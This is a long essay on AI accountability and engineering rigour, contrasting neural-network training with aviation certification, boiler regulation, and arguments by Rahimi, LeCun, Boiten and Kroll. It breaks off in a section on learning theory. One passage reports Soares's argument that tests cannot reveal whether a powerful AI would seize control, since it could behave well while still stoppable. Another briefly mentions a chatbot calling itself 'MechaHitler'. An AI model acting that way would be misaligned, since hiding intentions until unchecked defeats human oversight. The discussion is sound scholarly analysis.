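# Whether machine learning can become an accountable engineering discipline

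## How deep learning systems are made and what engineering requires

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of following one written by a programmer. Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks, which are mathematical functions that combine many simple units in layers. Most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI) depends on deep learning, including AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and chatbots such as ChatGPT. These systems often work very well, but Beisbart (2026) observes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that even computer scientists struggle to say why one of them gives a particular output.

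An engineer who signs off on a bridge can say what load it will carry and why, and is accountable if it falls. Critics of deep learning doubt that anyone can vouch for a neural network in this way. Defenders reply that people choose, test and deploy these systems and can answer for what the systems do. To judge between these views, it helps to know how people make a neural network and what vouching for a product involves in an older branch of engineering.

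### Training a network

Suppose a team wants a program that names the animal in a photograph. The team collects photographs and labels each with the right name to make the training data. It then chooses an architecture, which sets how many units (neurons) the network has, how many layers they form and which neurons send numbers to which others. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A large network can have trillions of weights. They start at random values, so at first the output is nonsense.

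The team also needs a measure of error, called the loss. One common choice is the squared difference between the network's output and the right answer, averaged over the training data. A procedure called gradient descent then lowers the loss step by step. At each step the computer calculates, for every weight, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss, and moves it a little in the helpful direction. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give the rule in one line:

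θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, t counts the steps, L is the loss, and ∇L is its gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. The learning rate η sets the size of the steps.

A network with a single weight w shows how the rule works. Its output is w times its input, and its one training example has input 2 and correct answer 6, so the loss is (6 − 2w)². If w starts at 1, the loss is 16 and its slope is −16. With a learning rate of 0.1, w moves to 2.6, then to 2.92, and approaches the correct value, 3. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first step overshoots to 5.8, the loss nearly doubles, and every later step increases the loss further.

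The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting people choose before training, as are the number of layers and the number of examples the computer uses at each step. In the toy case, people can calculate beforehand which learning rates will work (those below 0.25). According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026), they usually cannot do this for a real network and instead rely on extensive search, manual tuning and intuition.

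When training ends, the team tries the network on a test set of photographs kept out of the training data. According to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026), people usually accept and deploy the network if it does well, and if it does badly, they usually adjust the hyperparameters and train again, perhaps with a different architecture. Critics who call the field "alchemy" largely have this loop in mind.

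Language models go through the same process with a different task. In pre-training, the task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, so the text itself supplies the right answers. The resulting model continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means they continue training the same weights on examples or ratings chosen to shape how the model behaves. Nguyen describes two common kinds of fine-tuning. Instruction fine-tuning uses requests paired with suitable responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's judgments of the model's answers to shift the weights towards the sort of answer those people prefer. At deployment, developers often add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in plain language that does not change the weights.

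### What people write and what training produces

People write the code for the architecture, the loss, and the update rule. They also select the data, set the hyperparameters, and decide what human raters should reward. But they don't write the weights, which determine what the system does with any given input.

If an ordinary program misreads a date, a programmer can look for the line responsible and change it, but a neural network has no such line. Nguyen cites a well-known result in which image classifiers recognised cows far more readily against grass than on a beach. Cows and grass often appeared together in the training data, so gradient descent produced classifiers that relied on the grass, although nobody had intended them to.

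Philosophers call this condition opacity, and engineers speak of a "black box". The second name is a little misleading, because researchers can record every weight and every intermediate value at every step of training. Simon and colleagues conclude that "nothing about the learning process is hidden", but people do not understand what they are looking at. Stein and Raidl distinguish prediction opacity, where nobody knows which real-world patterns the finished network relies on, from learning opacity, where nobody fully understands how the weights came to have their values. Access does not remove learning opacity, since training still surprises the designers of networks, who have complete access.

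Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to the way training works. Small differences in the starting weights can greatly change the result, each update alters the conditions for the next, and the outcome is sensitive to the training data. They therefore suspect that some opacity is irreducible. Simon and colleagues see the same complexity but still expect a scientific theory, because they think the complexity conceals regularities. The two positions are closer than they sound, because researchers might learn to predict coarser quantities even if the paths of individual weights stay obscure, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules.

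Complexity is only one source of opacity. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites an older classification by Burrell that also includes technical illiteracy and corporate or state secrecy. The distinction has practical consequences for accountability because a regulator can order a company to disclose its data and test results, but no order would make a trillion weights intelligible.

### How engineers vouch for a rudder

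In established engineering, people first write down what the product must do. From these requirements they derive a specification precise enough to check, and then a design. Next they verify the product, and then they validate it. In NASA's systems engineering guidance, verifying a product means answering the question "Was the end product realized right?", or whether it conforms to its specification. Validating it means answering "Was the right end product realized?", or whether it does what the customer needs in the setting where they will use it. Engineers verify by analysis, demonstration, inspection or test, and if a result differs from what the specification led them to expect, they are supposed to stop and file a report. The product then goes into operation, and when it fails badly, investigators try to find out why.

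The rudder of an airliner, the hinged surface on the tail fin that swings the nose left or right, is a good example. *Proof of strength* (2014), in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires manufacturers to test control surfaces at limit load, the greatest load they expect in service. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), requires them to show, by analysis, test or both, that the aeroplane can fly on and land safely both after any single failure in the flight controls and after a control surface jams at any position it normally reaches.

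The wording about jams goes back to September 8, 1994, when USAir flight 427, a Boeing 737, crashed near Pittsburgh and killed all 132 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates such accidents, concluded that the rudder had most likely moved opposite to the pilots' command because part of a hydraulic valve had jammed. The NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, USAir Flight 427* asks the FAA to require that future airliners survive a jam at any possible deflection, unless the manufacturer shows such a jam to be extremely improbable. In 2000 the FAA announced a redesign of the 737's rudder controls, affecting nearly 4,000 aircraft. *FAA Orders Boeing to Redesign, Retrofit 737 Rudder Control*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that a panel of experts had found more than a dozen possible failures that earlier fixes had not addressed.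 The general rule on jams did not change until 2024, and it covers "normally encountered" positions, which are fewer than the NTSB had asked for.

So the sequence is slower and lets more faults through than a diagram suggests, and the 737 passed certification with the fault in it. But investigators could trace the accident to the part that probably caused it, and regulators could amend a specific numbered paragraph in the rules.

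This is hard to do with a neural network, starting with the requirements. In a process called flow-down, aircraft engineers break a requirement on the whole aeroplane into requirements on its systems, and then on each component. The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) warned in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators that the behaviour of learned systems may be difficult to describe fully in this way. No requirement on an aeroplane breaks down into a requirement on one particular weight. In ordinary training, the nearest thing to a specification is the loss together with the labelled examples. Because the loss is an average, a network can score well and still fail badly on a few inputs, whereas the FAA's rule covers any single failure.

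In its 2024 concept paper, EASA accepts that existing assurance methods do not fit machine learning and proposes extending them with "learning assurance". Developers would have to give grounds for confidence that they had found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network meets its requirements on new data. At that stage, the agency was willing to accept learned components only outside the most critical functions.

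### Explaining a system and answering for it

Writers on AI accountability mostly start from a 2007 definition by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. An actor is accountable to a forum if the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) gives developers and companies that deploy systems as examples of actors, and courts, supervisors and auditors as examples of forums. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications that use language models, also lists the standards for judging the actor and the process for calling it to account, and treats accountability as absent if any element is missing. In the rudder case, Boeing was the actor, the FAA was a forum, the airworthiness rules were the standard, and a compulsory redesign was the consequence.

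Some authors ask instead whether the AI itself can be accountable. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) finds that too often people cannot question it, let alone sanction it. *Follow the Norm* (2026) counts treating AI systems as moral agents among the barriers to accountability. The rudder case suggests why, since nobody sanctioned the valve itself. Accountability here therefore means that identifiable people must explain and justify a system's behaviour and bear consequences for it.

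It can be difficult to identify who is responsible for a system, which *Follow the Norm* lists as the problem of "many hands". One company may pre-train a language model, a second fine-tune it and a third offer it to customers, and each can blame the others. *No One to Blame* (2026) adds that the problem has become more pressing with agentic systems, which pursue open-ended goals over long periods with little human intervention.

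Being able to explain and predict a system is different from being accountable for it, though people often confuse the two. The NTSB could determine only what had *most likely* happened inside the valve, but Boeing still had to replace the design. Conversely, a ten-line script may be clear to everyone who reads it but have no owner, so nobody is accountable if it wipes a hospital's records.

They are still connected, because an accountable actor owes an explanation. A developer who cannot explain a particular output can still explain which data it used, what it intended the system for, and which malfunctions it thought possible. A court or an auditor often wants this account of the developer's conduct. The account is less satisfying when the harm came from behaviour that no test had revealed. Whoever is judging the developer then has to decide what a careful developer would have foreseen,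 and may have no good way to do so in a field with little predictive theory.

### Three kinds of rigor

Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of rigor to describe what deep learning has and lacks. Conceptual rigor is clarity about basic terms such as "intelligence". Epistemic rigor establishes scientific understanding, and Nguyen assesses it by whether researchers can reproduce, predict and explain results. Operational rigor secures reliable performance in practice through testing, monitoring and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule).

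Deep learning does fairly well on reproduction, since anyone can copy code and data, although two implementations of one algorithm sometimes perform quite differently. It does worse on prediction and explanation. Nguyen mainly concludes that operational rigor dominates the field. All engineering needs such rigor, but in aeronautics it rests on theory, and testing helps to ensure that an aircraft behaves as expected from well-understood constraints. In deep learning, Nguyen writes, operational rigor "substitutes for" prior understanding instead of deriving from it. Medicine is a closer comparison, because doctors also get reliable results from treatments whose mechanisms they only partly understand. However, developers can revise a model over and over in pursuit of a better score, which doctors cannot do with patients. The measure developers use to judge a model can also serve as the target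 for the next round of improvement, so scores can rise for years without a theory that explains why.

Nguyen reaches this view by surveying the field's methods and history, without measuring how developers spend their effort. Simon and colleagues are optimistic about theory, but they also say that people train networks by methods "discovered largely through trial and error". Nguyen does not think the imbalance is permanent. People could trace every step of the older symbolic programs, which followed explicit rules, but those programs failed outside narrow settings. Classical statistical learning used simpler models and had mathematical guarantees about performance on new data.

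Nguyen makes an exception for alignment, the effort to build systems that follow their designers' values or humanity's. Alignment concerns what a system must never do, and good benchmark scores are weak evidence that it won't do those things, so Nguyen thinks progress will depend on concepts and understanding. None of the three kinds of rigor determines who has to answer for a system, since a field could have all three and still lack any body with the power to question a developer and impose a penalty.

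## The arguments: trial and error against designer responsibility

Some writers argue that nobody can vouch for neural networks because people make them by trial and error, while others argue that somebody must because people chose to build and sell them. These arguments rest on different premises, so a good answer to one often doesn't answer the other.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received the "test of time" award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper they had written ten years earlier. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) traces the comparison to the 1960s, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used it to warn that an early success can make a line of research seem justified long after it has stopped deserving support.

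Rahimi and Recht (2017) explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that by "rigor" they mainly meant better experiments, although the speech was easy to hear as a demand for more mathematics. They complained that empirical work in the field had come to mean beating benchmarks or "trying things until they work". They wanted researchers to behave more like experimental physicists, who run controlled experiments to find out why something happens, and to use "because it worked" as a justification only as a last resort.

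Rahimi and Recht's main engineering complaint is about abstractions, which let an engineer use a part without knowing how it works, as a driver uses a brake pedal. The optimiser, the procedure that lowers the loss during training, should be such a part, so that a team could swap in a better one. But Rahimi and Recht say people adjust their architectures until the usual optimisers can train them. An optimiser that lowers the training error faster can then produce a network that does worse on new data. They call this a leaky abstraction, because improving one part may not improve the whole.

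The speech also gave three examples of unstable training. One began with a change in how the software rounded numbers. A colleague traced the problem to Adam, a popular optimiser that divides by 1 − β₂ᵗ at step t. The setting β₂ is usually 0.999, but the new rounding turned it into 1, so the program divided by zero. Rahimi and Recht conceded that this was an ordinary software bug but stood by the other two examples, in which the computer only added the same numbers in a different order. Computers round as they add, so the order slightly changes the sum. That slight change led gradient descent to a very different solution, even though the code had no bug to fix.

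Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that inventions almost always come before the theory that explains them. Theorists, he said, prefer simple phenomena and study complicated ones only once they become important in practice. He also argued that insisting on theory first harms a field. Neural networks already worked well, but researchers abandoned them for more than ten years in favour of methods they could prove things about, because there was no guarantee that training would converge on a good solution. LeCun compared this to searching for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

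*Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a reply on the blog Windows on Theory, grants that this is right for someone who only wants the keys, but argues that someone who wants to understand the terrain may do well to start where the light is good and work outwards. It also compares cryptography before Claude Shannon, and before Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, to alchemy, so a field can move past that stage.

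LeCun was answering the speech. There is less to disagree about in the addendum, where Rahimi and Recht say they want "more effort in justification, not less invention". Neither side discusses when it is acceptable to put a poorly understood invention into public use, but LeCun's historical examples are useful for considering that question.

### Engines, gliders and boilers

LeCun's list includes the steam engine, which preceded thermodynamics, and the aeroplane, which preceded aerodynamics. The dates support both examples. James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769, Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824, and the science took its modern form around 1850. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, before anyone had a working mathematical theory of wings.

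But Watt and the Wrights used experiments to guide their designs, rather than simply trying things until they worked. Watt experimented on a model of an older engine and found that it wasted most of its steam reheating a cylinder that cold water had just cooled. His great improvement, the separate condenser, remedied that loss. The Wrights began with published figures for the lift of wings. As a commenter on *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* points out, they found that much of this received wisdom was wrong and built up their own data. They did this by measuring model wings in a small wind tunnel. These precedents therefore support LeCun's view of theory and Rahimi and Recht's view of experiments.

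LeCun's account also stops at the invention. Once steam engines were driving American riverboats, their boilers exploded often and killed many people. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to run experiments on the causes, and discredited some popular explanations, such as the idea that overheated boilers filled with hydrogen. In 1838 Congress required inspections. Under the same law, courts were to presume that a steamboat's owner had been negligent if its boiler burst, unless the owner could show otherwise. That law did too little, and in 1852 Congress added licences for engineers and a test in which inspectors filled the boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure. After an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, the state wrote a detailed code for building boilers. The American Society of Mechanical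 Engineers then published its own in 1915, some years before A. A. Griffith explained how cracks spread through a brittle material.

People can regulate a machine, and hold its owners responsible for it, before anyone fully understands it, as they did with boilers. But boiler inspectors knew that pressure burst boilers and could measure it, and a boiler that held at one and a half times its working pressure would probably hold at the working pressure too. To apply this precedent to neural networks, someone would have to find a test whose results carry over to ordinary use in the same way.

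### Parts that nobody can check separately

Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University, thinks the search for such a test is hopeless for today's networks. Writing for BCS, the British professional body for computing, Boiten starts from the premise that software with serious effects needs a development process that people can manage, inspect and account for. Software engineers achieve this through compositionality, which means they can work out what a system does from what its parts do and how they fit together.

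In a payroll program, for example, one module calculates tax, another calculates pension contributions, and a third adds up the payslip. Engineers can test the tax module alone, which is called a unit test, and then rely on it wherever they use it. They can measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run, and write more tests for the rest. If the tax comes out wrong, they can repair that module and rerun the old tests to check that nothing else has broken.

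Boiten's next premise is that the behaviour of a neural network is emergent. A precise formula describes each neuron, but neither the formulas nor the connections help much to explain what the whole network does. This is almost the exact opposite of compositionality, and it prevents engineers from using their tools. They cannot write a unit test, because the network has no part that corresponds to "tax". Test coverage is meaningless, because every input involves the entire network, and testing one photograph gives little evidence about the next. Engineers also cannot repair one fault in isolation, because retraining changes weights that other behaviour depends on.

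That leaves tests of the complete system, which Boiten calls a drop in the ocean. Even a black-and-white image just 28 pixels on each side has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, or about 10²³⁶. Many networks also respond differently to the same input, so a correct answer shows only that the system *can* get that question right. Boiten concludes that professional responsibility rules out current AI in any serious application, and that further progress of the same kind won't change this because the reasons are foundational.

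The point about coverage seems to me hard to answer, but the claim about repair is too strong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is otherwise as pessimistic as Boiten, describes an exception in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares. In late 2024 many language models answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce found strong activity inside a small model that they had previously linked with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. As dates or verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity linked with dates and verses, the model answered correctly. So at least one network had internal structure that people could connect with a fault. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line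 program.

Boiten is also a little hasty to call regression testing impossible. Developers can rerun their old tests after retraining and will catch some new errors that way. But unlike the payroll engineers, whose modules are separate, they have no reason to believe that behaviour they did not test has stayed the same.

Another reply is to accept everything Boiten says about networks but deny that it settles the matter. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that engineers should aim for "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". Jeffrey Snover (2026), a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, likewise objects to treating the AI as the whole system when it is one component. Engineers have long built dependable systems around undependable parts by adding monitors and backups. Boiten does accept networks in limited roles where something else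 can reliably detect and handle their errors, and in tasks such as weather forecasting, where nobody expected certainty.

The reply is stronger when the output is easier to check. If a network produces a train timetable, a short conventional program can confirm that no train is scheduled to be in two places at once, but no such program can confirm that a legal memo is sound or that an agent with access to a company's email has behaved sensibly. Developers are now selling systems for both of these uses.

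David Chapman criticizes current AI less severely than Boiten, who sees it as a dead end. According to Fluidity's *Do AI As Engineering Instead* (2024), a podcast reading of Chapman's work, current AI practice is not engineering, even when its aims are practical, because it does not rest on scientific understanding. Chapman thinks scientific and engineering work has been neglected, and the companion episode, *Do AI As Science And Engineering Instead* (Arnold and Chapman, 2024), says that such work could clarify the risks of current systems and lead to safer ones.

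Chapman's definition of engineering might exclude Watt, who worked without thermodynamics. The definition is more plausible if "scientific understanding" includes the kind of measured, limited knowledge that the boiler inspectors had. On that reading, Chapman's complaint is close to Rahimi and Recht's, and the field could address it gradually.

### "Grown" systems

Some people who run AI companies say much the same about their own products. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions, as a gardener does, but cannot predict the exact structure that results. In *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (Quanta Magazine, 2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg says that you can water a tomato plant and weed around it without knowing how it works.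 Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, explains that this is hard to convey to outsiders because they tend to assume that people understand anything people have made.

In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, also on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the metaphor to distinguish knowledge of how a model is grown from knowledge of the model itself. They argue that AI engineers know many subtle tricks for getting a more capable model out of training, but very little about the model they get. By contrast, they say, the builders of Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, could have explained what every number in it meant. An expert who says "of course we understand AI" may be telling the truth about the training code, but listeners may think the expert means the model.

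This confusion has reached governments. As *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recounts, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. LeCun and others signed the statement. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of models, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false. A partner at the firm later admitted it was false.

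In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares argues that if several teams had detailed, competing theories of how AI systems work, officials could listen to the scientists and decide whose plans to license. Without such theories, officials face many hopeful claims (the model rarely outputs bad words, it has failed our tests for deception) and have no good way to tell which ones matter. Soares also denies that testing could settle the most important case, an AI powerful enough to seize control. He compares it to testing whether Bob would abuse power as dictator of your country by first making him mock dictator of a town. Bob would know that the townspeople could still stop him, so you would learn little about what he would do with a real army.

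Boiten worries that testers can try too few inputs, while Soares worries that they cannot try the one that matters. A larger test set would therefore help with Boiten's worry but not Soares's. Soares's argument assumes that a future AI will pursue outcomes in a way that makes it comparable to Bob, and several commenters on the post doubt that the case for this assumption is rigorous. The argument applies less to an X-ray classifier, which has no prospect of seizing power.

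I think people can still be held responsible for a system that was grown. A dairy is responsible for contaminated milk even though nobody designed the cow. But calling a system grown does affect which faults it is reasonable to blame people for. On July 8, 2025, the chatbot Grok began to call itself "MechaHitler". *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that to understand the episode it matters whether Grok's builders told it to behave that way. If they did, they are to blame for the instruction, and if not, they still have to explain why they released a system without finding out that it could do this, and may be to blame for that.

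### Kroll's case against inscrutability

Joshua Kroll's *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) makes the fullest argument for holding designers responsible. People build a computer system for some purpose, and before they use it they decide that it is good enough for that purpose. They must have had reasons for that decision, and others can examine those reasons. Kroll says that people who call the system inscrutable make a category error, because they are looking at the mechanism when they should be looking at the decision.

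Kroll describes two ways to understand a system, named after the two ways a logician can define a set: by a rule, such as "positive even numbers below ten", or by a list, such as 2, 4, 6 and 8. Intensional understanding, like the rule, covers what the makers wanted, how they designed the system to achieve it, and why they preferred that design to others. An investigator gets it by asking who set the requirements and which alternatives the makers considered. Extensional understanding, like the list, comes from measuring what goes into the system, what comes out, and what then happens to people. Outsiders can get it even when the makers refuse to talk. The best-known example is an outside audit of COMPAS, a program that scores how likely arrested people are to reoffend.

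Design records and system outputs each make up for a weakness in the other. Design records can't show how a system will behave once conditions change, and no finite list of outputs can fully reveal the mechanism. Kroll puts much less trust in explanations of individual decisions, because a system can produce a plausible explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, and people already tend to believe machines too readily. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) disagrees about how much such explanations matter, arguing that people must be able to explain high-stakes decisions. It holds that they can do so even with opaque systems, as long as the AI supports a human decision and does not largely replace it.

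If understanding is always available in principle, then inscrutability is a choice. A company may keep its records secret or never make any. It may apply a learning algorithm to data without asking what the result should capture, or fail to log enough to reproduce a result, though computers are deterministic and engineers can make any program reproducible. Kroll wants to call the use of inadequate technology malpractice. Doctors can't foresee every outcome either, and we still punish those who fall below the standard of their profession. For the same reason, Kroll rejects the comparison of algorithmic harm with pollution, an unforeseeable side effect that nobody quite intended, which he says "pre-apologizes" for the failure.

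A dispute over health insurance shows that investigators can ask for a lot of evidence about people's decisions without having to interpret a model's weights. UnitedHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict in deciding how long to pay for patients' care after a hospital stay. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, a Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the system went live. The company fought for years to limit what it had to disclose. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered it to hand over policies, training materials, employees' performance records and details of how its AI review board worked.

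Kroll's argument is weaker when he turns from institutions to the technology. He imagines a lender whose model learns that well-dressed people repay their loans more often. Good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and borrowers could dress up to get a loan, so Kroll says that a proper review should reject the model. But if the model is a neural network that takes photographs as input, the reviewers will discover that it relies on clothes only if they think of testing for them, just as somebody had to think of showing the classifiers a cow on a beach. Kroll also argues that complexity need not make a system inscrutable, because aircraft are very complex and still come with strong guarantees. But aircraft engineers get those guarantees largely by checking parts separately, which Boiten says can't be done with a neural network.

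Kroll concedes that learning technologies are generally hard to understand at the level of mechanism, that methods for testing machine learning models from the inside are "far from settled", and that almost nobody has worked out what sufficiently responsible behaviour would be. The last of these is a serious gap in a theory of malpractice. A court can compare a surgeon with other competent surgeons, but if every developer trains by trial and error, comparing one with another shows only that they all do it, not whether it is responsible.

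With those concessions, Kroll's and Boiten's positions are close. Boiten says a responsible professional would not use current networks for anything serious, and Kroll says someone who uses inadequate technology commits malpractice. But Kroll thinks careful validation can make an opaque network adequate for some purposes, while Boiten thinks it can do so only if something else catches the errors.

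### How mystery protects the makers

Campolo and Crawford use the phrase "enchanted determinism" for talk that presents deep learning systems as both beyond human understanding and uncannily accurate. People would hesitate to use a system that was merely mysterious, and they would ask how it worked if it were merely accurate. Together, the two claims suggest that the system detects something people don't and that nobody is in a position to dispute its results.

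One of Campolo and Crawford's examples is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Reporters wrote of genius and beauty after an unexpected move, although the program had found it through optimisation on an enormous scale. A more troubling example is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who used a neural network to guess sexual orientation from photographs on a dating site. The network was right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges. Wang and Kosinski suggested that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive. Campolo and Crawford reply that the focus on accuracy had displaced questions a scientist should ask, such as what the network was detecting and whether anyone should use faces in this way.

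They conclude that enchantment shields makers from accountability by giving them a ready excuse, "how could we have known?" *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) makes a related point about language models that developers train on a written "constitution" of principles. When such a model refuses a request or does something wrong, people discuss its character, and the model takes the blame "in explanation if not in law".

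Campolo and Crawford show how people talk, but not that a court or regulator has excused anyone because of it. Many of the statements they collect are sincere, since researchers who write that they don't know why a method works are usually telling the truth. An engineering field needs them to keep saying so, but a developer who admits this must still explain why it thought the product was fit to sell.

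### When a model has no single purpose

Kroll wrote in 2018, and most of his examples are systems with one job, such as scoring loans. A large language model drafts poems, repairs code and answers questions about medicines, and its developer can't list in advance everything people will do with it. If the standard is fitness for purpose, it is hard to say what the developer should have tested.

Kroll could answer that somebody always chooses a purpose in the end. A hospital that uses a language model to summarise patients' notes has decided that the model is good enough for that task, and can explain why. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) generalises this answer, arguing that human intention is present at every layer of a machine learning system, from the design of its objectives to its deployment, and that existing law on negligence, agency and employers' liability can be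 applied at each layer. A system would be an exception only if it could rewrite all its own objectives from first principles, free of any inherited human intention, and it would then no longer be machine learning as we know it.

Intention is a good guide to whom we should question, but a poorer guide to what they should have foreseen, because training often produces something that nobody intended. In practice, the hospital knows the purpose, but the model's developer holds the design records and may keep them closed. As *LAAF* notes, a typical product also depends on outside interfaces, document retrieval systems, and filters from other companies. The hospital therefore lacks much of the intensional understanding that Kroll expects of whoever puts a system to use, and the developer, who has it, never considered this hospital's notes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds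 it uncertain whether existing liability law can cope, partly because harms are difficult to trace to particular design choices.

Generality is only part of the problem. A steel mill can vouch for its beams without knowing which building they will go into, because it can state their strength, and an engineer can calculate from that whether a beam will hold up a particular floor. Nobody can yet state a property of a language model that would let a hospital calculate how often the model will leave an allergy out of a summary. The hospital has to test for that itself, on its own notes, and test again when the developer updates the model. So the objection to Kroll seems to me partly right. Someone does choose each use, but often with little information about how the model will perform in it.

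*No One to Blame* says that most research treats failures of accountability as obstacles that better standards and audits could remove. It goes further and asks under what conditions no amount of effort would be enough. Kroll would presumably answer that there are none, since a company that can't justify a use can always decide against it. That works as a rule for the company but is less help to someone the system has already harmed.

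### Blame and compensation

A paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, separates the question of who is to blame from the question of who has to pay compensation. It argues that the two questions require different information and that answering one does not settle the other.

Suppose the hospital's summary omits a patient's penicillin allergy, a doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient is badly hurt. To award compensation under a no-fault rule, a court needs to know that the summary left out the allergy, that the omission led to the injury, and who must legally pay. It can establish all this from the notes and the prescription. To assign blame, it also has to ask what the developer and the hospital knew, what they tested, and what a careful organisation in their place would have done. How the network works matters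 to blame mainly because it affects what anyone could have foreseen, and therefore what a careful organisation would have done.

The law mixes the two more than this suggests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that American product liability, though called strict, has moved towards negligence in design cases, where the victim has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. For a neural network, that could mean showing that different training data or a different fine-tuning procedure would have prevented the omission. Without predictive theory, the victim may have no way to show this short of training another model. For manufacturing defects, the law imposes liability without proof of fault. The paper considers such a regime viable for AI, but thinks private insurance would be more efficient. The steamboat law of 1838 took a middle course, letting owners avoid liability by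 proving that they had been careful but not requiring victims to explain the explosion.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) is less hopeful and says that AI strains strict liability as well as fault-based liability. Even a no-fault rule requires tracing the harm to somebody, which is harder when several companies have contributed to a product. The European Union recognised how hard it is for victims to prove their case when it proposed an AI Liability Directive, but it never adopted the directive.

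Compensation alone would not amount to accountability in Bovens's sense, because a company with good insurance could pay every victim and never explain anything. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) also distinguishes liability from accountability. It describes the opposite failure, in which nobody can work out who was responsible, everyone treats the harm as an accident, and the victims are left to bear the "bad luck". A no-fault rule would protect victims from that without any advance in the science of deep learning, though it would still be difficult to decide whether the developer had been careless.

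### What evidence each author would accept

Imagine that a company offers a network that looks for collapsed lungs in X-rays, and that it has made no mistakes on 3,000 images from the hospital that wants to buy it. If those images are a random sample of the ones it will see in use, the hospital can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. (If the true rate is p, the chance of no errors in n images is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n.)

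LeCun would probably count this as strong evidence and not make the hospital wait for a theorem. Rahimi and Recht would want to know why the network succeeds and ask for experiments that change one thing at a time. Chapman would ask for something similar, because he thinks a good score without scientific understanding is not yet engineering.

Kroll might accept the network without an explanation of its weights. He would ask who chose the images, who decided that 1 in 1,000 was good enough, and whether the company would keep measuring after the hospital bought a new scanner. Campolo and Crawford would look for the history behind the labels and want patients and doctors to be able to dispute the results.

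Boiten would not accept the test as sufficient, no matter how many images the company added. He might accept the network as an assistant if a radiologist or another program could reliably catch its mistakes. He says he would love to see neural networks with parts that engineers could verify separately, though that appears hard. Such networks would answer his main objection.

Soares and Yudkowsky are concerned with far more powerful systems, for which they think no score would be enough. Soares would count it as understanding if researchers could write, by hand, small programs that do things people can now get only by training a network, and could also identify a model's strange failures before anyone came across them by trial and error.

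## Theory that predicts training results

Engineers calculate how much load a bridge will carry before it is built. A team about to train a large neural network would similarly like to know how low the loss will fall, which hyperparameters will work and how the finished system will behave. Researchers can now often predict the loss and can calculate some of the hyperparameters. They are much less able to predict behaviour, which is what hospitals and courts care about.

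### Why the older guarantees fail

Classical learning theory asked when a rule that fits its training examples will also work on new ones. The answer depends on how many rules the learner could have chosen from, because with enough candidates one of them will fit by luck. Suppose a team uses 50,000 random examples to pick the best of a million candidate rules. A standard theorem then gives 95% confidence that the error rate on new examples from the same source exceeds the error rate on the old ones by at most

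√[(ln H + ln 20) / 2n]

where H is the number of candidate rules and n the number of examples. Here that comes to 1.3 percentage points, which is a useful promise.

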